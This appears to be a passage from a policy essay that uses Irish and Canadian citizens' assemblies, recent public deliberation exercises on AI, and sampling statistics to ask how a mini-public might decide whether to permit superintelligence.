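The Convention met from December 2012 to March 2014, according to Innovation in Politics' *Irish Constitutional Convention 2013*. Its 100 members were 66 ordinary citizens, 33 politicians and an independent chair. A polling company chose the citizens at random from the electoral register, balanced by sex, age, region and social class.

Ireland's Convention on the Constitution spent one weekend, in April 2013, on same-sex marriage. Members heard from lawyers, a specialist in family therapy, campaigners for marriage equality and the Irish Catholic Bishops' Conference, and talked at small tables between the sessions (Convention on the Constitution, 2013). Of the 96 members who voted, 79% were in favour and 18% against (BBC, *Opinion group votes in favour of gay marriage in Ireland*). Even if all 33 politicians in the Convention voted yes, at least 43 of its 66 citizens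 must have done so too.

The government had promised to reply to each report within four months, but took about six for this one. In May 2015, 62.1% of Irish voters approved the same-sex marriage amendment on a turnout of 60.5%. Democratic Audit's *The legalisation of same-sex marriage in Ireland was a triumph for deliberative* (2015) called it the first time a mini-public's recommendation had led to constitutional change.

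Support for the change was 17 points higher in the Convention than in the referendum. Deliberation may have won some members over, or the politicians among them may have been keener on the change than the public was. The two votes alone aren't enough to distinguish these explanations. As a forecast of the referendum, the Convention's 79% would have been right about the winner but would have greatly overstated the margin.

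### Abortion

In 1983 Irish voters approved the Eighth Amendment to the constitution, which gave a pregnant woman and the unborn child an equal right to life. The Citizens' Assembly of 2016–18 considered the amendment as its first topic. This time the members included no politicians. A market research company recruited 99 members to match the census on age, sex, class and region, and Laffoy chaired the assembly.

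They met for five weekends between November 2016 and April 2017. Laffoy told the committee they had heard from 25 experts, 17 advocacy groups and six women directly affected by the clause, over about 80 hours. The public sent in more than 13,000 submissions. She had planned four weekends but added a fifth to give members time to settle the wording of their ballot papers.

According to the Citizens' Assembly record of that last weekend, members voted 79 to 12 against keeping the clause as it was. They then voted 50 to 39 to replace or amend it instead of deleting it, and 51 to 38 for a new provision that would explicitly let parliament legislate on abortion. Sixty-four percent wanted the law to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. Of that group, 48% would have allowed this up to 12 weeks of pregnancy, 44% up to 22 weeks, and 8% with no time limit.

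The parliamentary committee accepted the general direction of the assembly's recommendations but not all of the details. Newstalk's *Oireachtas committee issues report recommending repeal of 8th amendment* (2017) noted that the committee preferred simple repeal, which the assembly had rejected. IrishHealth's *Committee recommends repealing the Eighth* (2017) reported that the committee voted 14 to 6 for repeal, and 12 to 5 with four abstentions for abortion on request up to 12 weeks. Eighty percent of the assembly's members would have allowed abortion where the foetus had a serious abnormality that was unlikely to be fatal, but the Oireachtas' *Article 40.3.3 should be repealed simpliciter* (2017) records that the committee decided the law should not permit it.

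The final proposal, listed in the official record at Referendum.ie as "regulation of termination of pregnancy", replaced the old clause with a power for parliament to regulate abortion by law. On this point it was closer to the assembly's version than to the committee's. On 25 May 2018, 66.4% of voters approved it, on a turnout of 64.1%.

How closely voters agreed with the assembly depends on which of its votes is compared with the referendum. The share of members who didn't want to keep the clause, 87%, was 21 points above the referendum result, while the share who wanted abortion without restriction, 64%, was two points below it. The closer match is weak evidence of agreement, because members were answering a different question in that assembly ballot, and almost half of the 64% wanted a far later limit than the one the committee had recommended.

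Agreement between a referendum result and an assembly's recommendation does not prove that voters followed the assembly. Irish opinion on abortion might have moved far enough by 2018 to produce a yes vote whatever the assembly's 99 citizens had recommended. The assembly could still have mattered by persuading politicians that a referendum was worth the risk. Laffoy said its conclusions had surprised some sections of society, which suggests that at least some politicians had misjudged what citizens would accept. Catherine Noone, who chaired the parliamentary committee, pointed out that separate processes, one of citizens and one of politicians, had both recommended change.

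The referendums in the table also suggest that one vote may not settle the question of superintelligence. In 1983, 66.9% of Irish voters supported putting the clause into the constitution, and 35 years later almost the same share voted to remove it. Women had lived under the clause in the meantime, but Ireland could still reverse a decision that a later generation regretted, whereas voters who permitted superintelligence might be unable to reverse theirs.

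### The family and care referendums

The Irish constitution recognizes only families based on marriage. It also says that the State will try to ensure that mothers do not have to take jobs "to the neglect of their duties in the home". In 2020 and 2021 another assembly of 99 citizens considered both passages as part of a wider inquiry into gender equality. It met mostly online because of the pandemic.

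The assembly's members were unusually united, and they considered the wording carefully. The *Report of the Citizens' Assembly on Gender Equality* describes how organizers first offered them two replacements for the passage on mothers. Both recognized the value of care, and the stronger one committed the State to reflecting it in policy. Just over 71% of members wanted wording that would bind the government more tightly. The lawyers then drafted a version that "obliges the State to take reasonable measures" to support care, and 80.9% chose it in the final ballot.

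The parliamentary Joint Committee on Gender Equality treated the assembly's report as a blueprint and decided not to reopen the arguments. In *Unfinished Democracy* (2022), the committee proposed wording for all three of the assembly's constitutional recommendations and asked for a referendum in 2023. The government wrote different amendments and left out one of the three recommendations.

| Subject | What the assembly recommended | What the government proposed | Referendum, March 2024 |
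|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Protect family life, including families not based on marriage (98.9%) | Recognize families founded on marriage or on "other durable relationships" | 32.3% yes, 67.7% no |
| Care | Oblige the State to take reasonable measures to support care in the home and the wider community (80.9%, against a weaker version) | The State would "strive to support" the care that family members give one another | 26.1% yes, 73.9% no |
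| Equality | Refer explicitly to gender equality and non-discrimination (96.6%) | Nothing | No vote |

The phrases in quotation marks come from Ireland Votes' *39th Amendment, 2024* and *40th Amendment, 2024*. On the family, the government arguably did what the assembly had asked, since the assembly had voted for a principle and "durable relationships" was one way to express it. JURIST's *Ireland voters reject constitutional amendments aimed at changing the definition of family* (2024) notes, however, that the parliamentary committee had suggested a broader definition. On care, the government departed much further from the assembly's recommendation. Members had specifically asked for an obligation but got a promise to try, and the new text covered only care within families, although they had also wanted support in the wider community.

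Coimisiún Toghcháin, Ireland's electoral commission, also had only about six weeks to inform the public. Both houses passed the bills on 24 January 2024, and a minister set polling for 8 March, according to the commission's *Report on the Referendums on Family and Care* (2024). The referendums took place nearly three years after the assembly voted, compared with 13 months for the abortion referendum. AI systems can change a great deal in three years, so voters might be judging a different technology from the one an assembly had examined.

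Irish voters rejected the amendments even though every party in parliament except the small, socially conservative Aontú supported them, according to International IDEA's *Irish voters reject constitutional changes* (2024). McMorrow's *In Ireland, voters reject referendums on definition of family* (2024) reported that the care amendment lost in every constituency and drew the highest share of no votes of any Irish referendum.

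### Was the government's wording to blame?

If the rewriting caused the defeat, the result is weak evidence about whether voters accept what assemblies recommend, because they never voted on the assembly's proposal. Mary Lou McDonald, the leader of the opposition party Sinn Féin, took roughly this view. eolas Magazine reported that she blamed the government for acting alone and said that as prime minister she would hold the referendums again with the assembly's wording. But Leo Varadkar, then prime minister, said the government had struggled to convince people that they needed the referendum at all, "let alone the detail or wording".

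The best evidence comes from Coimisiún Toghcháin's *Family & Care Referendums Voter Survey* (2024), in which interviewers questioned 3,557 people as they left 185 polling stations. Among people who voted no in the family referendum, 27% cited vague or unsatisfactory wording, the most common reason. Another 17% saw no need for change, and 16% felt they lacked information. Among no voters in the care referendum, 25% cited a lack of clarity or information, 16% saw no need for change and 12% objected to the wording.

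Voters who objected to the vague wording may not have preferred the assembly's wording. Only 8% of no voters on the care amendment said they worried that the State would have less responsibility. Another 7% were concerned about the effect on carers and the people they look after, and 5% about the rights of people with disabilities. A firmer obligation on the State would have been most likely to win over these three groups. But about a third of all no voters would have had to switch for the amendment to pass, and the three groups make up only 20% even if nobody gave more than one of these reasons.

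The assembly's version would therefore have needed the votes of many people who just found the proposal unclear. It might have won them, since "obliges" is plainer than "strive". It might also have lost some yes voters who were happy with a symbolic change but not with a new claim on public money.

The rewriting probably did some damage that a survey of voters' reasons would miss. In a post-mortem in the Jersey Evening Post, one speaker acknowledged that some charities and campaign groups had supported the original idea but felt unable to campaign for the government's version. Voters who said in March that they lacked information might have had more if those groups had campaigned. On balance, the government's wording made a defeat more likely and a heavy defeat much more likely, but the assembly's own text might also have lost.

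In the survey, 57% of respondents said they had voted no in the family referendum, compared with 68% in the actual count, and the pollsters think no voters were more likely to refuse an interview. Only 7% of the respondents who voted no in that referendum gave distrust of the government or a protest as their reason, but the people who refused may have had different reasons, such as a stronger distrust of official bodies.

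### Whether voters knew about the assembly

MacKenzie and Warren's idea that voters could use a mini-public's advice as a guide only works if voters know the mini-public exists. The same survey covered people who had just voted on amendments that started in a citizens' assembly on gender equality. Of these voters, 47% correctly said that the assembly had taken place, 39% weren't sure and 13% thought it hadn't. Presumably even fewer could have described what it recommended.

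On the family amendment, 57% of yes voters had heard of the assembly, compared with 41% of no voters. The assembly's support may have persuaded people, or people who follow politics closely may be more likely both to have heard of an assembly and to vote yes. The survey gives a little evidence against the second explanation, because about 65% of both yes and no voters correctly answered a question about whether parliament can amend the constitution by itself. But yes voters were also more likely to have used the electoral commission's material (74% against 62%), and people who already favoured an amendment may have taken more interest in where it came from.

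Jane Suiter, one of the academics who advised the Convention, thinks the gender equality assembly got too little media and public attention because it met online, according to *"No" in referendums on gender equality*, an article on a German website about citizens' assemblies. She also criticized the hasty choice of International Women's Day as the referendum date. If she is right about meeting online, an assembly on superintelligence that met mainly by video would have the same problem, and a global assembly would be hard to run any other way.

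Of those who voted no on the family question, 41% knew that an assembly had met. They may have thought the government had distorted the assembly's advice, or not cared what the assembly thought. Either way, knowing that other citizens had studied the subject was not enough to make them vote yes.

### Two Canadian assemblies

In Ireland, politicians decide what to put to voters after an assembly reports, so it is hard to say whether voters in 2024 were rejecting the assembly's ideas or the politicians' version of them. British Columbia and Ontario each asked a citizens' assembly to review the voting system and promised in advance to hold a referendum on any new system the assembly recommended, so voters there judged the assembly's own proposal.

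British Columbia's assembly recommended a new electoral system almost unanimously. Most voters supported it in a referendum, but the government had required more than a simple majority, and the proposal fell just short. In a second referendum a few years later, a clear majority voted against the same system. Ontario's assembly also recommended a new system by a wide margin, but voters there rejected it in their first vote on it.

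The Ontario result shows that voters can reject an assembly's own proposal, so the government's interference may not explain all of Ireland's 2024 defeats. Fishkin's claim about considered judgment could still be right, because Ontario's voters had not spent months studying electoral systems and might have supported the proposal if they had. But the result means that an overwhelming vote inside an assembly is poor evidence of how everyone else will vote, even when nobody has tampered with the proposal.

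Under a high threshold like British Columbia's, a ban on superintelligence could survive a vote in which most people wanted to lift it. The second referendum partly supports the rule, because if a bare majority had been enough the first time, the province would have adopted a system that most voters opposed by the second vote. However, if the system had been adopted, voters might have grown used to it by then.

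### How unclear questions favour the existing law

In Ireland, no voters were less confident than yes voters that they understood the proposals. On a scale from 0 to 10, 45% of yes voters on the family amendment rated their understanding at 8 or more, compared with 31% of no voters. On the care amendment, the figures were 49% and 31%. This doesn't prove that confusion causes people to vote no, because someone who dislikes a proposal may call it confusing. But voting against a constitutional change is reasonable if you can't tell what it would do.

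A question about superintelligence would be far harder than one about durable relationships. If many voters respond to an unclear proposal by keeping things as they are, the result could depend on existing law. Confused voters would tend to keep a ban already in force, but if companies were free to develop superintelligence, the same voters would tend to reject a proposal to stop them. An assembly could reduce the confusion by publishing a short account of its reasons, though the Irish survey suggests that many people wouldn't know who had written it.

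Varadkar's complaint about necessity relates to another difference between the Irish votes. In remarks reported by the Jersey Evening Post, he contrasted the 2024 referendums with those on marriage and abortion, in which people could see what would change as soon as the yes side won. In a referendum on whether to permit superintelligence, supporters could promise new medicines, but not soon after the vote or with certainty. Opponents could describe a danger that is just as uncertain but much worse than going without those medicines.

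### If the assembly and the voters disagree

Irish voters may be comfortable with assemblies partly because assemblies don't make the final decision. That would fit the reluctance to empower mini-publics that Goldberg and colleagues found in Ireland. The 2015 and 2018 votes are not evidence that the Irish would let an assembly change their constitution without a referendum.

Suppose a country followed the Irish sequence and lifted a ban on superintelligence only if an assembly and then the voters approved. Either could keep the ban in place by saying no. If the assembly said yes and the voters said no, assembly members could fairly complain that they had studied the evidence and most voters hadn't. But the voters would also bear the risk, and a government that overrode them would struggle to claim "strong public buy-in". If the assembly said no, the ban would stay even if a well-funded campaign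 could have persuaded a majority of voters to lift it.

An assembly would probably attach conditions to its permission, and the care amendment suggests that a government eager to proceed could soften them before the referendum. A rule that developers must prove their systems are controllable might reach the ballot as a rule that they should strive to prove it. Voters who knew only that an assembly had approved superintelligence could then vote for something its members would have rejected. In Ireland the weaker text lost, but only 8% of those who voted no on care said they were worried about the State's reduced responsibility, so it would be unwise to count on voters noticing such a change. The law could require the ballot to carry the assembly's own text, or let the members vote again on any rewritten version before it went to the public.

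## What have deliberative bodies been asked about AI, and what did they answer?

Most people who have deliberated about AI have had no choice comparable to that of Irish voters, who could at least reject the change put to them. As of late 2026, no organizer seems to have asked a mini-public whether to build, pause or prohibit superintelligence or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Organizers have asked how chatbots should behave, what companies should let AI agents do, and how governments should use or regulate particular systems. Participants in several of these exercises came to view AI more favourably but still asked for limits on it.

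### Forums on chatbots and agents

In October 2023, Meta and Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, which Fishkin directs, held one of the largest exercises. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) reports that 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States took part in a weekend deliberative poll on chatbots. A control group of another 1,108 people answered the surveys without deliberating, which helps researchers separate the effects of the discussion from those of other events at the time.

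People in each country met separately by video. Software managed the queue of speakers, prompted quiet members to talk, and helped each group write questions for panels of competing experts. The groups considered 38 proposals on matters such as which sources a chatbot should draw on, how human it should seem, and whether people should be free to use one for romance. The organizers also asked participants whether AI has a positive impact.

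| Country | Participants | Said AI has a positive impact, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil | 336 | 77.6% | 81.7% |
| Germany | 402 | 56.4% | 61.0% |
| Spain | 414 | 65.8% | 74.6% |
| United States | 393 | 49.8% | 54.4% |

All four increases were statistically significant. But with 393 participants, each American figure has a margin of error of about five points, so neither is precise enough to establish whether the public was above or below 50%. If a law had required majority support for permission, a weekend's discussion would have changed the result from a narrow refusal to a narrow approval.

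Alice Siu, associate director of the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, said in the lab's *Navigating the Future of AI* that the shift in participants' views underscored the value of informed discussion. She could have said the same if participants had become more hostile to AI. Participants learned about AI's faults as well as its benefits. In Spain and the United States, agreement that chatbots reproduce biases in their training data rose by more than 11 points.

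The share of participants who had used ChatGPT or a similar chatbot also rose by 7 to 12 percentage points, depending on the country. Some may have liked AI better because they had tried it, but an assembly deciding whether to permit superintelligence could not try it first.

Meta and Stanford later held forums on AI-powered wearable devices with 300 Americans and 250 Indians. *Deliberative Democracy Lab Releases Findings on Public Attitudes Toward AI Wearables* reports that both groups strongly supported letting users control when the devices capture data. But Americans preferred to leave the use of wearables in public to individuals, whereas Indians slightly preferred government rules. Members of a body that tried to authorize superintelligence for several countries might likewise disagree about who should decide before they reached the decision itself.

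In November 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab ran its first Industry-Wide Forum, on AI agents, which can plan and act on a user's behalf. The forum had 503 participants from the United States and India, and the lab's partners were Cohere, Meta, Oracle, PayPal, DoorDash and Microsoft. The lab's *People Shaping AI* reports that participants favoured agents for low-risk tasks and were wary of using them for medical and financial ones. They were open to the riskier uses if companies added safeguards, such as requiring the user's approval before an agent completed an action. The announcement gives no percentages, so it is hard to tell how many participants still objected to those uses.

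### When governments use or regulate AI

In a Norwegian experiment, Sveinung Arnesen and colleagues, including Fishkin and Siu, came closer to asking for permission. They held a deliberative poll on whether public officials should use AI to help decide where to settle refugees, how to run a welfare-to-work programme and whom to release on parole. According to the abstract on Stanford CDDRL's *Science and Technology* page, participants became more supportive overall after they learned about the three cases.

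Because the experiment had a control group, it is better evidence that deliberation can raise support for AI than a comparison of opinions before and after. But Norwegian officials already make all three kinds of decision, and a participant could reasonably prefer a flawed algorithm to a flawed official. Citizens considering superintelligence would be comparing its dangers with the life they have now, which they would keep if they refused, rather than with another way of doing the same job.

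In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a deliberative poll on the Colorado Consumer AI Act, a state law on algorithms that help make decisions about people. *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* reports 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. They discussed AI in workplaces, health care and housing, consumer rights, and the legal duties of companies that develop or use such systems. The act covers predictive algorithms, not the generative systems behind chatbots. The Colorado sample also had a margin of error of nearly 14 points, so the poll could give only a rough idea of what Coloradans would think.

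That same month, Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, assembled a working group that met in private to fix the act. Clark Hill's *CO Working Group Agree on Fix for Controversial CO AI Act* (2026) describes its members as experts from industry, civil rights and privacy. This group, rather than the 254 participants, negotiated the compromise, and it announced a unanimous plan in March 2026. A new statute then dropped several of the original duties, according to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law, but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026). Companies that use such algorithms no longer have to write a detailed risk management policy or complete a long impact assessment.

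In May 2026, California's government opened an online survey to all residents about what the state should do about AI's economic effects, and it planned video discussions among a random, representative group for June. The Los Angeles Times opinion article *Can California's new online platform help rebuild democracy?* (2026), written by a supporter of the project, gives examples of the choices involved, such as whether to tax the AI industry or protect California's lead in it.

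### Citizens who chose their own issues

The EPFL AI Center, part of the Swiss technical university EPFL, gave citizens more freedom. In November 2025, it worked with the University of Geneva to convene an assembly of 40 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. According to the center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026), the organizers wrote to 7,000 randomly selected people. A survey about AI drew 734 responses, and 177 of the respondents were willing and able to attend for four days. The organizers chose the members from these 177 by a lottery weighted to balance traits such as age, sex, education and political views.

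Members first heard from experts and two members of the national parliament. They then identified eight groups of issues, reduced them to five, and drafted 20 proposals. They asked for a federal office for AI, an independent body to audit AI practices, a tax on providers whose AI causes lasting job losses, and a label for work made by humans. They also wanted stronger copyright protection and steady public funding for AI research.

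None of the 20 proposals would stop or pause the development of AI. Members were free to propose this, so its absence is better evidence that they didn't consider a ban a priority than its absence from a poll with fixed questions would be. But the published programme lists no session on superintelligence, and people seldom propose banning something that nobody has described to them. In the survey beforehand, 63% of respondents were very or extremely concerned that AI could become too powerful or uncontrollable, a worry that might lead to such a proposal.

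Some of that concern appears in the report's preamble, which the organizers based on members' spontaneous remarks at the end. Members adopted the motto "AI, good servant, bad master", opposed letting AI make decisions in their place, and called for limits on its capacity to decide autonomously. Yet in the exit survey they reported, on average, a more favourable view of AI than before. People can therefore come to see AI more favourably and still want to keep it under firm control. A general question about whether AI is good or bad would not capture that wish for control, so it would be a poor guide to how the same people would vote on superintelligence.

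An earlier American assembly also had 40 members. Its organizers chose residents of 21 states at random and convened them by videoconference for eight days to discuss high-risk AI, according to their account in Tech Policy Press, *Public Participation Is Essential to Decide the Future of AI*.

In Brussels, researchers asked a citizens' jury about a hypothetical AI system that would decide who got electricity during a shortage. *Deliberating the Algorithmic Future* describes how they used speculative fiction and AI-generated pictures to help jurors imagine it. Organizers of a panel on superintelligence would probably need similar aids. But the same jurors could reach different verdicts after a story about a cured disease than after one about a lost war, so the choice of fiction would matter as much as the choice of experts.

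### Public input for AI companies

AI companies have also asked the public for advice without convening a deliberative body. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project gathered suggestions from the public. These were about how Claude should behave once Anthropic had decided to build it, so they couldn't authorize or forbid the company's next model.

OpenAI's Democratic Inputs programme supported a more elaborate process, which Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) describe in *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*. In large online dialogues, software searched for points of consensus using bridging-based ranking, which favours statements that appeal to people who otherwise disagree. OpenAI's GPT-4 model turned those points into draft policy clauses, experts and the public revised them, and the public voted on the result.

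A ranking that rewards agreement is a sensible way to find rules most people can live with, but it is poor at showing whether a country is divided over something fundamental, because it tends to push down both "build it as soon as possible" and "never build it". A policy on superintelligence might then consist of safeguards that both camps liked, without settling whether to build it.

Google DeepMind researchers have since tried letting AI systems deliberate on people's behalf. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (Anthis, Burke and colleagues, 2026), 746 people helped divide an AI safety budget among four priorities. The study compared three methods: people discussed the budget themselves, had an AI agent interview them and then speak for them, or gave their views to a single AI that wrote the policy alone. Most participants preferred to take part themselves, but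 they liked having an agent better than relying on the single AI. Agents closed 82% of the gap in perceived fairness between the single AI and direct discussion.

Even in the direct version, each participant talked with four AI agents playing other people, so the experiment measured how much people like deliberating with machines, which may differ from how much they like deliberating with each other. In a separate test with simulated people, an agent had more influence over the budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or be less cooperative. Agents based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those based on four competing models. If such agents had represented the 100 million adults in Ruth's country, her influence on the verdict could have depended on how well she wrote instructions and which company's model she used. Anthis and colleagues recommend using the method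 to amplify human input, not to replace it.

Citizens can also use AI as a tool while they discuss something else. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a report on a July 2026 workshop in Seoul, describes an assembly in which 50 randomly chosen residents of a Seoul district discussed climate policy. AI sorted and summarized comments from other citizens for them. In a poll of 57 workshop participants, the statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail once they face real political incentives.

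### Companies as sponsors

AI companies have been partners in several of the largest exercises. Meta chose the four countries for its 2023 forum, all of which have many Meta users. In its announcement of the Industry-Wide Forum, Stanford named six companies as partners but did not say who paid for what.

There is good reason to involve companies, since they can change their products more quickly than a legislature can pass a law. Joelle Pineau, Cohere's chief AI officer, said the forum's conclusions underscored the importance of the company's existing priorities of security, privacy and safeguards. She did not report that the company had changed course, however, and as with the Danish panels, agreement with the participants does not show that they had any influence.

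Stanford had academics and non-profits, including the Center for Democracy and Technology, check the forum's briefing materials for balance. The university's Freeman Spogli Institute, which houses the lab, warned in *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI* that companies may overlook ethical problems "for the sake of market competition and profit". Tech Policy Press' *Let the Public Govern AI* is more hopeful and presents Meta's forums as a sign that the industry is embracing deliberation.

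Even when the materials are balanced, the sponsor still influences what people discuss. A company can sell its chatbot whether or not people think it should seem human, so it has little to lose from a debate on that question. A debate about whether to build its most valuable future product would be a much greater threat, and a company that financed one would have an obvious interest in the answer.

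Landemore and Tang also argue that independent safety evaluators can't reassure a rival company or government when the laboratories engage them and define the thresholds they use. Rivals would have the same reason to distrust a citizens' panel that a laboratory had paid for. Landemore and Tang want their proposed global assembly to be independent of both laboratories and national governments.

A university can have a stake in the outcome too. EPFL's AI Center organized the Swiss assembly and shared its cost with the foundation Stiftung Mercator Schweiz, and an EPFL professor gave the opening lecture. The citizens then recommended lasting public funding for AI research and gave EPFL as an example of a possible recipient. They rated EPFL's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and respondents to the earlier survey trusted universities more than technology companies, by 57% to 10%. So the recommendation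 may well have been the citizens' own idea, but anyone who disliked it could easily object that EPFL had helped run the assembly and stood to benefit.

### The question nobody has asked

In almost all of these exercises, the organizers treated the existence of the technology as settled.

| Exercise | What organizers asked | What they treated as settled |
|---|---|---|
| Norwegian experiment | Whether officials should use AI in three kinds of decision | That the AI would exist |
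| Meta's 2023 forum | How chatbots should deal with users | That companies would offer chatbots |
| Colorado poll | How to regulate predictive algorithms | That companies would use them |
| Industry-Wide Forum | How companies should develop and deploy agents | That they would develop them |
| Engaged California | What the state should do about AI's economic effects | That AI would have such effects |
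| DeepMind experiment | How to divide a budget among four safety priorities | That the money would go to those four |

These assumptions were reasonable for products already on sale, and a participant in Norway could at least oppose each use. But people who answer questions about how to deploy a technology have not agreed that anyone should develop it. Someone who thinks agents should ask before spending her money may also wish that nobody had invented them. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) argues that citizens' assemblies have struggled to redefine the issues given to them and tend to treat a ready-made question almost like a mathematical problem. If so, participants are unlikely to ask whether superintelligence should be built unless an organizer raises the question.

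Lazar and Pascal do ask, in a policy brief published by Harvard's Ash Center, whether democracies should allow the pursuit of AGI at all. *Deliberative Polling*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a deliberative poll on AGI. The Edinburgh Futures Institute reports in *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* that a group of stakeholders has recommended a permanent British assembly on AI. *From Clicks to Consensus* (2026) proposes letting mini-publics consent collectively to the use of people's data, which is closer in form to authorization. All of these are arguments or proposals.

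The closest thing to a verdict came from a group that was not a mini-public. Starting in October 2025, Project Save the World, a campaigning organization, held five weekly sessions on the risks of AI for members who signed up and promised to study beforehand. Peace Magazine's *Deliberating About Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the final session, which was public, as a good example of how citizens' assemblies work. But the participants selected themselves, and people who join such an organization may worry about catastrophe more than most.

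Even so, they did not call for a pause. In Peace Magazine's *Project Save the World's "AI Risk Inquiry" Final Recommendations*, they wrote that the world would ideally pause AI development until designers had changed how AI systems choose their actions, but that this was unrealistic because important projects were already using AI. If a law had promised to enforce their answer, their reason for rejecting a pause would have disappeared, and they might have voted for one. Advisory exercises could therefore understate how many people would refuse superintelligence if their refusal were binding.

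### From these answers to an authorization vote

The exercises so far suggest that deliberation about AI need not make people more afraid of it. Attitudes to AI softened in Norway, in Switzerland and in all four countries of Meta's forum, whereas British attitudes to GM food hardened as people became more involved in the subject. One likely reason is that people already benefit from AI, while GM crops had offered shoppers little. In the Swiss survey, 87% of respondents had used an AI tool, and 62% were satisfied with the results.

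Superintelligence might resemble GM food more than a chatbot in that its benefits would lie in the future. Participants who learn how a chatbot works may find it less mysterious and therefore less alarming, but those who learn how little experts agree about controlling superintelligence could easily become more alarmed. Both effects could occur, so a rise in support for today's AI after deliberation is weak evidence about whether deliberation would raise or lower support for superintelligence.

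The exercises are a better guide to the kind of answer a panel might give. Like the lay panels on GM crops, participants tended to accept a technology with conditions. Those in the Industry-Wide Forum wanted users to approve an agent's important actions, and the Swiss citizens wanted limits on autonomy. A panel on superintelligence would probably look for similar terms. But a person can usefully approve an action only if she understands what it will do, and a superintelligence would by definition be far better than she is at working that out. Requiring human approval, which made people comfortable with agents, might falsely reassure the panel, or the panel might reject superintelligence once it saw the difficulty.

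The Swiss respondents strongly distrusted technology companies. Such distrust would probably count against permission, much as distrust of the government did in South Australia. Citizens might then be more favorable to a project run by a public body, as the Swiss assembly was when it asked for more public research.

The existing results reveal very little about how much danger people would accept. *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should and Should Not Decide* (2026) argues that assemblies are exceptionally well suited to judging how much risk a society is willing to bear for its values. Yet the published findings on chatbots, agents and wearables don't show what chance of extinction, if any, participants would accept for a cure for cancer. The participants also had no power to impose that risk on other people. Someone who rates AI as beneficial in an online survey may vote more cautiously if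 her vote could help lift a ban, because she would then share responsibility for the consequences.

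## How many people are needed, and how should they be chosen?

When 70 of the 100 members of Ruth's assembly vote to permit superintelligence, she can object that a different 100 people might have refused. If the members were a simple random sample and decided independently, she would almost certainly be wrong. Even in a country split exactly in half, fewer than one draw in 20,000 would produce 70 votes for permission. But members of real assemblies influence one another, and nearly everyone invited declines, so the vote is much weaker evidence than that figure suggests.

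### Sampling error

Pollsters express the luck of the draw as a margin of error. For a random sample of n people, of whom a share p give some answer, the margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

In about 95% of samples, the result will fall within this distance of the true figure for the population. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split, so the table below uses p = 0.5. The third column gives the chance that most members would grant permission even if 55% of the public would refuse it after deliberating. The last column gives the number of yes votes that an assembly drawn from an evenly split public would reach less than 5% of the time.

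| Members | Margin of error | Chance of a majority for permission if 55% of the public would refuse | Yes votes that are unlikely to be luck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 25 points | 35% | 12 (80%) |
| 99 | 10 points | 16% | 59 (60%) |
| 151 | 8 points | 11% | 87 (58%) |
| 501 | 4 points | 1% | 270 (54%) |

A consensus conference of 15 would therefore get a close question wrong about a third of the time. An assembly of 99, the size of Ireland's, would get it wrong one time in six, which is still an alarming chance of permitting superintelligence against the public's considered judgment. Each extra member helps less than the last, because organizers have to quadruple the size of a body to halve its margin of error.

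Small bodies are adequate when the public is less divided. If 70% of the public would refuse permission, a panel of 15 would vote to grant it only about 5% of the time. But nobody knows beforehand how the public would divide after hearing the evidence, so a legislature should plan for a close result.

Most organizers settle for far fewer than 501 people. In *The Limits of Representativeness in Citizens' Assemblies*, Spada and Peixoto (2025) found a median of 40 participants in a database of mini-publics kept by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Only six cases had more than 800. Decades ago, the political scientist Robert Dahl proposed such bodies with about 1,000 citizens deliberating for a year.

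A small body can also miss whole groups. A group that makes up 2% of the population will have no member in a random body of 99 about 13.5% of the time, and none in a body of 15 about 74% of the time. In Ruth's country that group would be two million adults. If they were people with incurable diseases, the assembly might never hear Daniel's argument from anyone who shared his situation.

### Setting the threshold

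Several handbooks on mini-publics advise adopting a recommendation only when about 80% of members agree. A practitioner quoted in *How representative is it really?*, an exchange of letters with Spada and Peixoto, argued that this rule helps make up for small samples. It does protect against a sample that happens to favor permission more than the public does. If 55% of the public would refuse, a random body of 99 has less than one chance in 50,000 of producing even a two-thirds vote for permission.

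The same rule would block permission that most people wanted. If 60% of the public approved, a body of 99 would have a simple majority for permission about 98% of the time but would reach two thirds only about one time in ten. A larger body would reach two thirds even less often, because its vote would usually be closer to 60%. For a body of 501, the chance would be less than 1%.

The bar for permission depends on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly permitting superintelligence is L times as bad as wrongly refusing it, where "wrongly" means contrary to what most of the public would decide on reflection. Permission is then worth granting only if the chance that most people would approve exceeds L/(L + 1). If L is 9, the chance must exceed 90%.

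Suppose that before the vote every level of public support seemed equally likely, and let L be how many times worse a wrong permission is than a wrong refusal. In a random body of 99, 56 yes votes would be enough if L were 9, 62 if it were 99, and 65 if it were 999. A two-thirds rule requires 66. Sampling error alone therefore justifies requiring two thirds or more from a body this size only if the legislature thinks a wrong permission is about a thousand times worse. The legislature could still justify the rule by arguing that a bare majority shouldn't expose everyone else to a risk of death.

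A vote count also provides little evidence about whether superintelligence would kill everyone, which would make the permission wrong even if the public would have approved. If 95 of 99 members approve because they all believe the same mistaken safety estimate, the size of the majority does not reduce that risk.

L is smaller if delay also does harm. Refusing does little harm if a new assembly can reconsider the question next year and nobody suffers in the meantime, but great harm if superintelligence would have saved Daniel and many others that year. Someone who thinks the two mistakes are equally bad should want a simple majority, while someone who takes Hinton's 10–20% seriously will probably want a much higher threshold. By choosing the threshold, the legislature takes a side in the dispute it has asked the assembly to settle.

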